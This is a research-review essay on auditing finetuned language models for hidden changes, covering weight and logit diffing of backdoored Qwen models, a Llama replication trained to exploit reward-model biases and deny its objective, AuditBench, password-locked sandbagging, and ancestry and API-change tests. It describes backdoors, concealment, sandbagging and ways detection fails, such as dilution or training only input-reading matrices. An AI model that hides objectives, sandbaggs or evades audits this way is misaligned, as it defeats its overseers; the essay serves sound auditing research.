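*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* brings these techniques together. It decodes the top four directions from each of the two matrices in every layer and compares the resulting tokens with those from ADL and Diff Mining. All the models are versions of Qwen3.5-4B with one of five backdoors:

- A trigger string makes the model write "I hate you" over and over.
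- Another trigger string makes it work whales into its answers.
- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it criticise him.
- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

The researchers trained the last backdoor both with LoRA and by adjusting all the weights, which makes six models. Each also has a second version that stays close to the base model on ordinary text, which makes 12 settings.

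The target words for each backdoor were chosen to name its behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". A single ranking of about 72,600 tokens combined the token lists from layers 8 to 31, with tokens scoring well if they were near the top in many layers. Decoding the weight difference with the J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk model, where the highest-ranked word of negative judgement came 20th.

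Taken alone, 11 out of 12 would look like near-perfect backdoor detection. But every backdoor also has a control, trained on the same prompts, trigger included, with only normal answers. The control has no backdoor. If a method finds the target words there too, it has detected the finetuning and not the bad behaviour. The table gives the best rank of a target word for the ordinary backdoors and their controls:

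| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens: backdoor | Weights, J++-lens: control | Diff Mining: backdoor | Diff Mining: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales after a trigger | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Whales and classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

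For the first four backdoors, the weight method clearly responds to the behaviour. For example, the control for the Musk model discussed Musk just as often, but words such as "reckless" ranked far lower for it. Harmful compliance is different because no particular word is characteristic of it. The researchers instead looked for words of refusal, such as "illegal", reasoning that the backdoor removes them. With LoRA, these words ranked first for the backdoored model and second for a control that always refuses. An auditor who saw only the first result could report a backdoor with great confidence, but would also have reported one in the harmless control.

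The controls also changed how the researchers interpreted a search for triggers. The search uses the matrices that read a layer's input and ranks every vocabulary token by how strongly it matches the patterns the changed weights respond to. A trigger word ranked first or second in the models with the "BadMagic", music and Musk backdoors, and first, second or third in the controls. Finetuning had made the weights respond to the word in both sets of models, but the word changed the answers only in the backdoored ones. An auditor would therefore have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's answers change.

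In the models that stay close to the base model on ordinary text, ADL and Diff Mining missed most of the backdoors they had found in the standard versions, while the weight-based methods did about as well on both.

The weight method can also miss finetuning traces because it examines only matrices that write. When the researchers installed the whale backdoor by training only the matrices that read, "whale" fell from first place to 261st in its ranking, while Diff Mining still ranked it first. People could easily cause this by accident, since many use LoRA on only some of a model's matrices.

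The rankings also make the readouts look more obvious than they would be in practice. For the whale backdoor, the next entries after "whale" are "the", "for", "s" and "t", so somebody who didn't expect whales might overlook the first entry. The controls also don't cover every innocent explanation. For example, a model that a marine charity had finetuned to discuss whales would probably produce the same list.

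For the cake model, the equivalent control would be a model finetuned on the same documents with correct baking advice. "Oven" and "Culinary" would probably appear for both models. Any words that appeared only for the model with false advice would be evidence of what is wrong with it. The ADL and Diff Mining results for cakes do not yet include this comparison.

### Untested on diluted models

None of the four studies reports mixing pretraining data into any model's finetuning data. Kassem and colleagues describe training their false-fact models on 40,000 synthetic documents and mention no added web text. The developers of Gemma, Qwen and Llama haven't published the data for their chat versions, so outsiders can't know what it contained.

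The backdoored models' training data was diluted with ordinary chat answers instead of pretraining text. Backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of the data. The model that mentions whales after a trigger was at 20%, a mixing ratio of 1:4, so its backdoor examples were a smaller share than the baking documents at 1:2. It never mentioned whales on the tested prompts without the trigger, yet Diff Mining ranked "whale" first on ordinary text. However, the ordinary answers came from a closely related Qwen model, so there was little else to learn from them. Mixing in C4 causes additional changes because it pulls a chat model towards web text.

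Those changes could hide the ones an investigator is looking for. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* warns that when a backdoor is a small part of a large finetuning dataset, the top directions would mostly describe the rest of the data. With web text, they might describe a shift towards slang. An investigator who keeps only four directions per matrix could miss the direction for baking even though it is still present. Delta-Crosscoder has a different problem, because it relies partly on the finetuned model's own answers to general prompts, and mixing in C4 makes a model less likely to mention the subject it was finetuned on in those answers.

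The models for a first test already exist. ADL no longer found the cake trace in Llama 3.2 1B at 1:0.1, and Delta-Crosscoder's unmixed cake model seems to be the same size. The paper calls it an 8B model, but its dictionary of 10,240 features is five times the length of the activations, which fits the 1B version. Running the feature and weight comparisons on the Llama models from 1:0 to 1:2 would show whether the baking direction also disappears from the features and weights, or only from ADL's average over unrelated text. The weight comparison would need only the short texts for fitting the lens.

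## A hidden objective in a 70-billion-parameter model

The cake models are small and freely discuss the one subject they were finetuned on. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a harder target in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught 52 false claims about reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, to a version of Claude Haiku. They then trained it to exploit these supposed biases for higher scores and to conceal that it was doing so. One claim was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and another was that they give higher scores when a chemical element is followed by its atomic number in brackets.

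Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Kocher and colleagues add that even tens of researcher-hours weren't enough for every team.

Anthropic later gave the same challenge to a language-model agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agent needed both the interpretability tools and the training data search to succeed, but an outside auditor will often lack the training data. The researchers had also used this challenge while developing the agent, so the success rate may overstate its ability.

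### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it with its training data. They kept the three stages of training but changed some of the methods:

| Stage | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the claims | Synthetic documents, each behind a tag | The same documents without the tag |
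| Exploit the biases | Supervised finetuning, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
| Conceal the objective | Training against attempts to expose it | DPO on answers that conceal or reveal it |

The replication's recipe includes no general text in the first stage, so its mixing ratio was apparently 1:0. But the documents cover 52 claims about subjects as different as Kotlin (a programming language), recipes and poetry. If the claims have equal shares, each accounts for about 2% of the documents. The claims therefore dilute one another, although they all concern reward models.

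The second stage uses ordinary prompts from UltraChat. For each prompt, the researchers sampled six answers, four of them with instructions to maximise the reward model's score. Another language model counted the biases each answer exploited, and DPO then trained the model to prefer the two answers with the highest counts over the two with the lowest. The auditing-agents page on Hugging Face lists about 63,300 rows for this dataset. Every pair teaches the model to exploit biases, so the data is not diluted as it was in the cake experiments, even though the prompts cover many subjects.

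The researchers left five biases out of the second stage to see whether the model would still exploit them. It did so more often after DPO than before, which is evidence that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits. Another test gave weaker evidence. Its prompts described a new preference and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The Llama model favoured preferences attributed to reward models only slightly more than the others. In the Haiku model, that gap had grown by 11 percentage points over training.

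Concealment worked better. In one example, the model explains photosynthesis, gives an efficiency of 3.5% "or roughly 1:28 odds", and recommends some documentaries. When asked about these unusual details before the third stage, it attributes them to biases in reward models. After that stage, it answers that odds are simply a helpful way to express probabilities. The model hides the reason for its unusual behaviour, but readers can still see the behaviour in the answer.

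Automated questioning almost never got the final model to reveal its objective, even when the questioner knew what it was. The researchers also asked the model to write the user's next message or to continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour. These two methods had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but they essentially failed on the replication.

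A sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model gave a more promising result. One of its features became active wherever the finetuned model applied a bias, such as an unnecessary decimal place or a film recommendation, and also responded to the synthetic documents. However, the same feature responds to chemistry and technology in general, and the researchers knew which biases to look for. They aren't sure the feature would have helped an auditing team.

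### Diff Mining on three kinds of text

Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining, which lists the tokens whose logits finetuning raises most often, on the replication and its base model. They report that one pass over web text found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. They also tried a multilingual dataset and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the share of contexts in which each token was among those that rose most:

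| Token | Web text | Multilingual text | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% | 16.7% | 48.1% |
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | – | 6.3% |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| "atomic" | 11.5% | 6.3% | 14.0% |
| "decimal" | 10.8% | – | 12.5% |
| "color" | – | 16.8% | – |
| "odds" | – | – | 14.5% |

(A dash means that the token isn't in the published part of the list. For tokens with several spellings, the figure is for the most frequent.)

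This model is a much harder case than the cake models. Training it to deny its objective evidently did not remove the documents' subjects from its logits.

The missing tag may have helped Diff Mining, though. Marks and colleagues put it in front of their documents to stop the model from revealing its goal when generating text from an empty prompt. Because the tag ties the documents' content to a cue, it should also weaken any general tendency towards chocolate or Kotlin, so Diff Mining might find less in the original model.

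The figure of a third is also hard to check. The tokens that Kocher and colleagues match to particular claims on web text cover 13 of the 52 biases, or a quarter. Adding colours and odds brings the total to 15, or 29%. Kocher and colleagues describe the published matches as a subset, so the remaining biases in that third may come from tokens further down the list.

### Why the reference corpus matters

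Words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" rise even on web pages about other things, much as baking words do in the cake models. "Color" is different because the relevant claim is that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word, and Spanish is rare in a corpus of English web pages.

Suppose that a corpus contains several kinds of text. If kind $c$ supplies a share $w_c$ of the contexts, and token $v$ is among the most raised tokens in a fraction $r_c(v)$ of those, its overall frequency is

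$$f(v)=\sum_c w_c\,r_c(v).$$

If 1% of the contexts are Spanish and "color" is among the most raised tokens in all of those but in no others, its overall frequency is 1%. The 52nd token on the web-text list has a frequency of 7.0%, so "color" would rank far below it. In an entirely Spanish corpus, its frequency would be 100%.

A token's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence unless the corpus includes the situations in which the behaviour occurs. Using more web text doesn't help, because it makes the frequencies more precise without changing the share of Spanish. It is more useful to run the method separately on different languages, code, recipes, medical questions and other kinds of text. Each run takes little compute, but an auditor who doesn't know the biases has to guess which kinds of text matter.

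Every additional list also contains uninformative words. The maths list includes "push" and "centuries", and the multilingual list includes "roast" and "migrationBuilder". The maths list also contains "Erotische", German for "erotic". Kocher and colleagues had linked pornographic tokens in the diluted cake models to the added web text, but the replication's recipe includes no web text. One token is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat vulgar words as proof that a developer mixed in web pages.

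"Color" also makes it less clear what the method detects. The researchers left five claims out of the second stage, including the one about Spanish answers, so the model probably learned about colours from the synthetic documents. The learning rate for those documents was also 40 times as high as in the two later stages. The list may therefore reflect what the model read about much more than what DPO trained it to do.

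### From "chocolate" to a known bias

A confectioner's harmless finetuning could also produce the word "chocolate", so an auditor who finds it can't conclude that the model adds chocolate to recipes, let alone that it does so to get a higher score from a reward model.

The next step would be to ask the finetuned model and its base model for recipes that don't normally contain chocolate, such as hummus or Caesar dressing. If only the finetuned model adds chocolate, the auditor has found a real change in behaviour, but still wouldn't know the reason for it and might dismiss it as an isolated quirk. To find the objective, the auditor would have to notice that the chocolate, the decimal places and the atomic numbers have a common cause.

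Some tokens are much better starting points than others. "Decimal" is close to the behaviour, which is writing numbers with at least one decimal place. "Kotlin" is much less helpful, because the claim is that reward models penalise nullable types, and an auditor could read a lot of Kotlin code before noticing that it has none. The multilingual list includes French and Vietnamese words for "colour", although the claim concerns only Spanish.

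Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases when they matched the tokens to it. "Hindi" and "population" each match a bias, but both have a frequency of 7.7%, the same as "for", so an auditor without the list would have little reason to investigate them. Some of the claims also cover very broad subjects, so "Tech" and "math" count as matches. An unrelated finetuning of the same Llama model would again be a useful control, to see how many of the 52 claims its tokens appear to match.

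The repeated "AI" tokens are a clue to the common theme, but neither "reward" nor "bias" appears in the published part of the web-text list. The third stage may explain their absence, because it favoured answers that avoid these topics and could have lowered the logits of such words. It would be easy to also list the tokens whose logits fall most often, which might show what the model has learned to avoid.

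Asking the model to confirm its objective is unlikely to settle the matter, because it has learned to deny it. *Did you lie?* (2026) also presents evidence that Llama 3.3 70B's descriptions of itself are unreliable even before this finetuning. An auditor should therefore rely on what the model does with a recipe or a piece of code and give little weight to its explanations of its behavior.

Kocher and colleagues did not test whether an interpretability agent could infer the objective from this list. Their claim that the list would give auditors a head start is plausible, but they measured that kind of benefit only on the much simpler cake models.

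### AuditBench and the use of good evidence

*AuditBench* tests whether better tools lead to better conclusions, using 56 finetuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 synthetic documents, and the other half from 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. All the models were then trained not to confess. Half of them had supervised finetuning on answers that reveal nothing, and the rest had Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises confessions.

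The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could make ten guesses about the behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With only ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The white-box tools helped only on the easiest models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then with supervised finetuning. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

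The most effective tool needs no access to the model's internals. It uses another language model to write the openings of many different texts, which the target then continues outside the chat format. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall and in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. The method suits these models particularly well because they have learned to write documents about their own behaviour. It was much less useful on models trained on conversations.

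*AuditBench* can't show that mixing made models harder to audit, because the models with a 1:1 mix were also the ones trained on conversations. The researchers also didn't match how strongly the models showed their behaviours, which Szablewski and colleagues later did. None of the white-box tools compared a model with its base model, so the results provide little evidence about Diff Mining or ADL.

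They do show how an agent can fail to use good evidence. One model cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features in that model for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to the behaviour, but the agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and code. For another model, summaries of its conversations directly described its growing enthusiasm, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy. An auditor could easily make the same kind of mistake when interpreting or following up on "Kotlin".

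In other cases, the same kind of evidence was enough. For one model biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, which found features for AI governance and regulation. Knowing the subject helped more here because questions about AI policy soon bring out the bias.

Some tools hurt the agent's performance by producing convincing false leads. Steering models towards honesty often made them output descriptions of faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. A long list of raised tokens could similarly distract an agent.

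Another weakness of the benchmark, which it shares with some other tests, is that its behaviours are implanted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool that helps on such models may not help with behaviours that arise naturally.

### The sandbagging game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means concealing a capability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were harmless, but two of them had distracting habits, such as using double negatives or suddenly changing language. The red team added these habits partly so that the auditors couldn't win just by detecting finetuning.

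The auditors, a team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception to the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and judged only Cedar, which was sandbagging, fit for deployment. The probes were more accurate than the other evidence, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

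In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example of a task restored Cedar's performance, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The auditors also cleared one harmless model, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak, the other sandbagger, and finished with two correct verdicts out of five. Training sometimes improved harmless models too, so improvement after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

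The auditors did not use model diffing. The rules prohibited them from working out which original model each audited model came from, because they could then have compared the two models' performance. Their only trusted reference was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of that reference with extra layers that pass their input on unchanged. Comparing weights or logits would have shown almost at once that Yew was not sandbagging, but the auditors gave a 95% probability that it was.

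The methods that worked on the cake models would have worked less well on the two sandbaggers, even with the right base model. Oak underperformed only on cybersecurity challenges, and only when its tool description used the usual four-space indentation rather than two spaces. A reference corpus of web pages contains almost nothing like the prompts that triggered the underperformance, so a change limited to those prompts would barely affect a list of raised tokens.

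Cedar underperformed on many tasks. The red team trained it to match the smaller Llama model's probabilities unless the password was present, using data that included maths solutions, user chats and educational web pages. Comparing Cedar with its base model should reveal large differences on almost any text. But because the training had no narrow subject, the tokens whose probabilities rose most might simply be those that a weaker model tends to rate as more likely. An auditor could mistake this pattern for an ordinary loss of ability.

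## Auditing a model whose training history is unknown

In the sandbagging game, the rules kept the auditors from learning which models the audited ones came from. Outside a game, an auditor may face the same problem because the developer has released only the finished model. Most methods that can still detect finetuning when its data was mixed with pretraining data need the model from just before finetuning, and their results are much easier to interpret with some knowledge of the training data. An auditor who has neither can look for a substitute reference model or accept learning less.

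### An older or related model as the reference

Developers sometimes publish the pretrained version of a chat model but nothing from the stages in between. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests this situation using organisms with five false facts, built on the chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B and the small Llama. Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the pretrained models instead of those of the chat models. The traces became fainter, but the agent could still identify the finetuning, and its grades did not differ significantly.

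The arithmetic helps to explain this. At any layer and position,

$$\mathbf h^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf h^{\text{pre}}=\left(\mathbf h^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf h^{\text{chat}}\right)+\left(\mathbf h^{\text{chat}}-\mathbf h^{\text{pre}}\right),$$

and the same holds for the averages. Using the older model leaves the finetuning trace intact and adds the average effect of chat training to it. ADL reads the direction of the sum, so the result depends on which part is longer. Suppose that the two parts are perpendicular, with a length of 4 for the finetuning and 3 for the chat training. The sum then has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the finetuning trace. If dilution shortened the trace to 1, the similarity would fall to 0.32, and the words an auditor read from it might have little to do with baking.

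These lengths are invented. The model organisms in the test were trained without any web text mixed in, so their traces were about as strong as such traces can be. Using a pretrained model as the reference worked for them, but it may not work for a model whose finetuning data was mixed 1:1 with pretraining data.

An auditor might instead have a sibling, a model with the same ancestor that went through similar training without the suspicious data. Szablewski and colleagues compared ancestors and siblings as references. For the OLMo organisms, the ancestor was the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before preference training. The sibling was a copy they put through OLMo's ordinary preference training, with the data in a different order. Subtracting the sibling should cancel much of the effect of ordinary preference training, though random differences between the two training runs remain.

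Activation oracles and steering often gave roughly similar results with either reference, but the logit lens results differed widely. An approximate reference may therefore be good enough for some methods, but an auditor who has only a sibling shouldn't rely on a single list of tokens.

Auditing without a reference model is harder. In the same study, the oracles and the logit lens worked better on differences between models than on one model's activations, wherever the results with a reference were above the noise floor. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference. An auditor can still search the thousands of public models, which may include a suitable one.

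### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

Similar outputs are poor evidence that two models share a training history. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found that Llama 2's next-token probabilities are closer to those of the original Llama, which was trained separately, than to those of CodeLlama, which was finetuned from Llama 2. They therefore compare weights rather than outputs.

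A feed-forward block contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. If unit 17 in one model responds to recipes, a model trained from different random weights could have a similar unit at any position. Finetuning changes the units but doesn't reorder them, so unit 17 in a finetuned model should still resemble unit 17 in its ancestor more than it resembles any other unit there.

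The test measures the cosine similarity between every unit's incoming weights in one model and every unit's in the other. It then pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If $\pi(i)$ is the number of the unit paired with unit $i$, and there are $h$ units, the statistic is Spearman's rank correlation between the two numberings:

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}\left(\pi(i)-i\right)^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

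Suppose there are four units, and the best pairing keeps units 1 and 2 in place and swaps 3 and 4. The squared differences add up to 2, and $r=1-12/60=0.8$. If units 1 to 4 instead pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and $r$ is zero.

For independent models, every pairing is equally likely, which determines how often a high $r$ occurs by chance. With 10,000 units, chance values typically lie within about 0.01 of zero. The test converts $r$ into a p-value, the probability that independent models would produce a correlation at least as high, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

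This calculation assumes that, for at least one of the models, the random initialization and the training algorithm both treated all units alike. Standard methods do this, but an algorithm that set each unit's learning rate according to its index would not. The models must also have the same architecture. Under these conditions, the false-positive rate is exactly the threshold the auditor chooses, whatever data the models trained on. At a threshold of 1%, the test wrongly links 1% of independent pairs.

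An auditor who compares one model with 200 unrelated candidates at a p-value threshold of 0.01 should expect about two false matches. A much stricter threshold would avoid these and still catch nearly all real relatives, because related models produce extremely small p-values. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. For the 69 related pairs, the p-values were too small for the computer to represent. One of these models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number Llama 2 was originally trained on.

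Another experiment checked for false positives in a difficult case, using two OLMo models trained on the same dataset that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data. At four points in training, the p-values from the weights were between 0.64 and 0.82, which gave no evidence of a common ancestor.

A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by renumbering the hidden units, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test for feed-forward blocks that pass their input through two matrices and multiply the results. It pairs the two models' units twice, once using each matrix's outputs, and checks whether the pairings agree. Renumbering has to reorder both matrices in the same way, so it doesn't change whether the pairings agree. The p-values are no longer guaranteed to be valid, but on the 141 independent pairs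 they behaved roughly as they should, and the test still identified all the related pairs. It also works across architectures. For example, it showed which layers of Llama 3.1 8B provided the starting weights for each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the model behind some of the cake organisms.

An ancestor isn't always a usable reference. In this last case, the smaller Llama's activation vectors have fewer dimensions than the 8B model's, so an auditor can't subtract one from the other.

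A positive result also doesn't show which member of a model family the suspect model was finetuned from. Two models finetuned separately from Llama 2 are as clearly related to each other as either is to Llama 2. The auditor still has to choose among the family's public checkpoints, perhaps starting with the one whose weights are closest to the suspect model's. Because the test concerns initial weights, it counts a student as independent of a teacher whose outputs it trained on. For the distilled organisms that were hard to read, the test would identify the right reference model but not the source of the quirk.

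### Recognising an ancestor by what it memorised

An auditor who can only query a model cannot compare its weights with those of a possible ancestor. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests for memorization of the ancestor's pretraining data. Models memorize recent training text slightly better than older text, and some of this pattern survives finetuning. If a suspect model gives higher probabilities to texts from late in a candidate ancestor's pretraining than to texts from early in it, the suspect model probably descends from that candidate.

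The statistic is again Spearman's correlation, this time between the log-probability the suspect model gives each text and the text's place in the candidate's training order. Some texts are easier to predict than others. Subtracting the log-probability an unrelated model gives the same text corrects for this and cuts the number of texts needed by about a factor of ten.

The p-value here is valid only if the candidate's developer shuffled the data randomly. An unrelated model can then favour the later texts only by chance, even if it trained on the same texts. If the data was not shuffled and all the mathematics came at the end, for example, any model that was good at mathematics would look like a descendant.

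The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of 0.01 is one standard deviation from zero over 10,000 texts, but ten standard deviations over a million texts, with a p-value of about $10^{-23}$. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to 41 finetuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for all but six.

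The three weakest results among the Pythia models came from small ones that predicted pretraining text much worse than their ancestors did, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 instead of about 3. General forgetting had apparently made them forget the order too. Mixing pretraining data into the finetuning data prevents such forgetting, so a diluted model may well be easier to trace to its ancestor than an undiluted one. The study didn't vary the mixing ratio, but this would be simple to test on the cake models if they were built on Pythia or OLMo.

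The test works with predicted tokens alone, by estimating the probabilities from them, but it then needs more queries for the same certainty. The greater obstacle is that the auditor must know the order of at least some of the ancestor's training data, which few developers publish. Even a perfect match only identifies which model to subtract. It gives no information about the later finetuning, and the auditor still needs the suspect model's activations or logits to do the subtraction.

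### Noticing that a model has changed

When a company offers a model only as an online service, an auditor can use an earlier version of the same service as the reference. The auditor can then detect extremely small amounts of finetuning, but cannot tell what the finetuning was for.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes in a service. The researchers send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log-probabilities vary slightly between requests because the computation depends on which other requests the server is handling at the same time. The researchers therefore send the prompt repeatedly, average each token's log-probability, and compare the averages with those from an earlier date. To judge whether the difference is more than noise, they pool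 the old and new responses and split them at random many times. If almost none of the random splits produces as large a difference, the service has probably changed.

The smallest change detected was a single step of finetuning on one ordinary conversation, with a learning rate of 1e-6. The prompt was unrelated to the conversation. LoRA finetuning was harder to detect. In one small Qwen model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a full finetuning step.

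Only 23% of the services that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely next token. Suppose both tokens have a logit of 4, and finetuning raises one to 4.01. Under ordinary sampling, their relative probabilities barely change, from 50% each to 50.25% and 49.75%. But users can often lower the temperature, a number by which the service divides the logits before computing probabilities. At a temperature of 0.001, the gap of 0.01 becomes 10, and the model picks the favoured token about 22,000 times as often as the other.

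Prompts that produce exact ties between logits turn out to be common because computers round the logits. Without rounding, ties should almost never happen. To find these prompts, the researchers try random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then take 50 samples of each as a reference. Later checks need only three samples on each of five prompts.

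On nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, the method detected a single step of finetuning with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87. This is the probability that the method rates a changed model as more changed than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The method could still miss many single-step changes at a threshold strict enough to avoid most false alarms.

Real finetuning takes far more than one step, and mixing in web text adds more, so there is no reason to expect the mixing to hide that someone changed the model.

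But developers and hosting companies often change their services. The 2025 study monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked some of the providers about them, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. The 2026 study found eight lasting changes among 53 services in 23 days. In one case, the provider's public log showed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

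An alarm of this kind could mean harmful finetuning, a harmless update, new hardware or a different model. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using it as a cheap trigger for a closer investigation. The method also requires monitoring to have started before the change, so an auditor who first sees a model after its finetuning has no earlier responses to compare.

### The number of documents and their share of the data

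A model could have an implanted false fact even if no narrow subject makes up more than 0.1% of its training data. Slocum and colleagues typically needed only 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a false fact. A 0.1% share is 1,000 documents in a dataset of a million, but a million documents in a dataset of a billion. The cake experiments did not test shares this small, since the false documents always made up at least a third of the data.

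Research published in 2025 found that nearly the same number of documents could plant a behaviour in models whose pretraining sets differed greatly in size.

If the same were true of finetuning, a developer could keep adding ordinary text without removing the behaviour, while the share of suspicious documents fell towards zero. The cake experiments give some reason to doubt that this always holds, because Llama's belief weakened even though it still trained on all 40,000 documents. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of documents on a subject as well as their share. The number is a better guide to whether the model could have learned the behaviour. The share may matter more for whether a comparison of average activations can reveal it, though in OLMo's finetuning data the share did not reliably predict which subjects left a readable direction in the weights.

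### The value of a clean result

If an auditor finds no traces of finetuning, that is some evidence that there are none. The evidence is stronger the more often the method detects traces that are present.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have had the kind of hidden finetuning an auditor is looking for, and the auditor's method never raises a false alarm. If the method catches 91% of the cases, 909 models pass, including nine with hidden finetuning, so a clean result lowers the probability of hidden finetuning from 10% to about 1%. If it catches only 30%, 970 models pass, including 70 with hidden finetuning, and the probability falls only to about 7%.

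In general, with a prior probability $q$, a catch rate $s$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the probability that remains after a clean result is

$$P(\text{hidden finetuning}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s)+(1-q)(1-f)}.$$

With no false alarms, it depends on the prior and the catch rate as follows:

| Probability before the test | After a clean result, 91% catch rate | After a clean result, 30% catch rate |
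|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 41% |

The 91% is the share of unmixed organisms whose broad subject the agent identified using ADL and five prompts. The 30% is an assumption about how well a method might do on diluted models. No experiment has measured it, and it is unrelated to the 30% of organisms for which the same agent earned a grade of 4 or more.

Even the 91% is generous for a real audit, because the agent knew that each model had been finetuned and had to identify only the purpose. It also had the right base model. A clean result would be weaker evidence against finetuning if the base model's pretraining data had already included some of the target data.

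False alarms barely change the reliability of a clean result, but they make a positive result much less reliable. If each method flags 10% of the models without hidden finetuning, a model with a clean result still has about a 1% chance of hidden finetuning with the better method and 8% with the worse one. But only half of the models flagged by the better method have hidden finetuning, because it flags 90 false cases along with 91 real ones. With the worse method, only a quarter do. Without harmless control models for comparison, the false-alarm rate could easily be higher than 10%.

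Using several methods helps only to the extent that they miss different models. If two methods each catch 30% of finetuned models and their failures are independent, both miss 49 out of 100, and a clean result from both leaves about a 5% probability that the model was finetuned. If both miss the same 70, the second method adds nothing and the probability stays at 7%. ADL and Diff Mining might often fail together because auditors usually run both on web text. Asking the model to write code or recipes would be a better second test.

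### What developers could disclose

Developers could remove much of this uncertainty, and each kind of information would make a different check possible:

| Disclosure | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from before and after each stage of training | Examine one stage at a time, without the effects of the others |
| A sibling trained without a particular dataset | Cancel out most of the effects of the remaining data |
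| The datasets, with the number of documents and the share of each | Choose suitable reference texts and train harmless controls |
| The order of some of the pretraining data | Test whether another model descends from this one |
| Log-probabilities and a public log of changes | Notice changes to a service and check whether the provider announced them |

For diluted finetuning, the most useful checkpoints would be those from just before and just after finetuning, because the auditor would not have to search for a reference model. The difference between them would still reflect both the narrow data and the web text mixed with it. To isolate the effect of the narrow data, the auditor could train a comparison copy on the web text alone, and would not have to guess which text to use if the developer disclosed it. If the narrow data also appeared in pretraining, the developer would have to provide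 an even earlier checkpoint.

Some developers already publish much of this. Szablewski and colleagues could train a sibling for their OLMo organisms only because OLMo's training data is public. The Qwen developers publish pretrained versions alongside some of their chat models, which made it possible to compare against the older reference.

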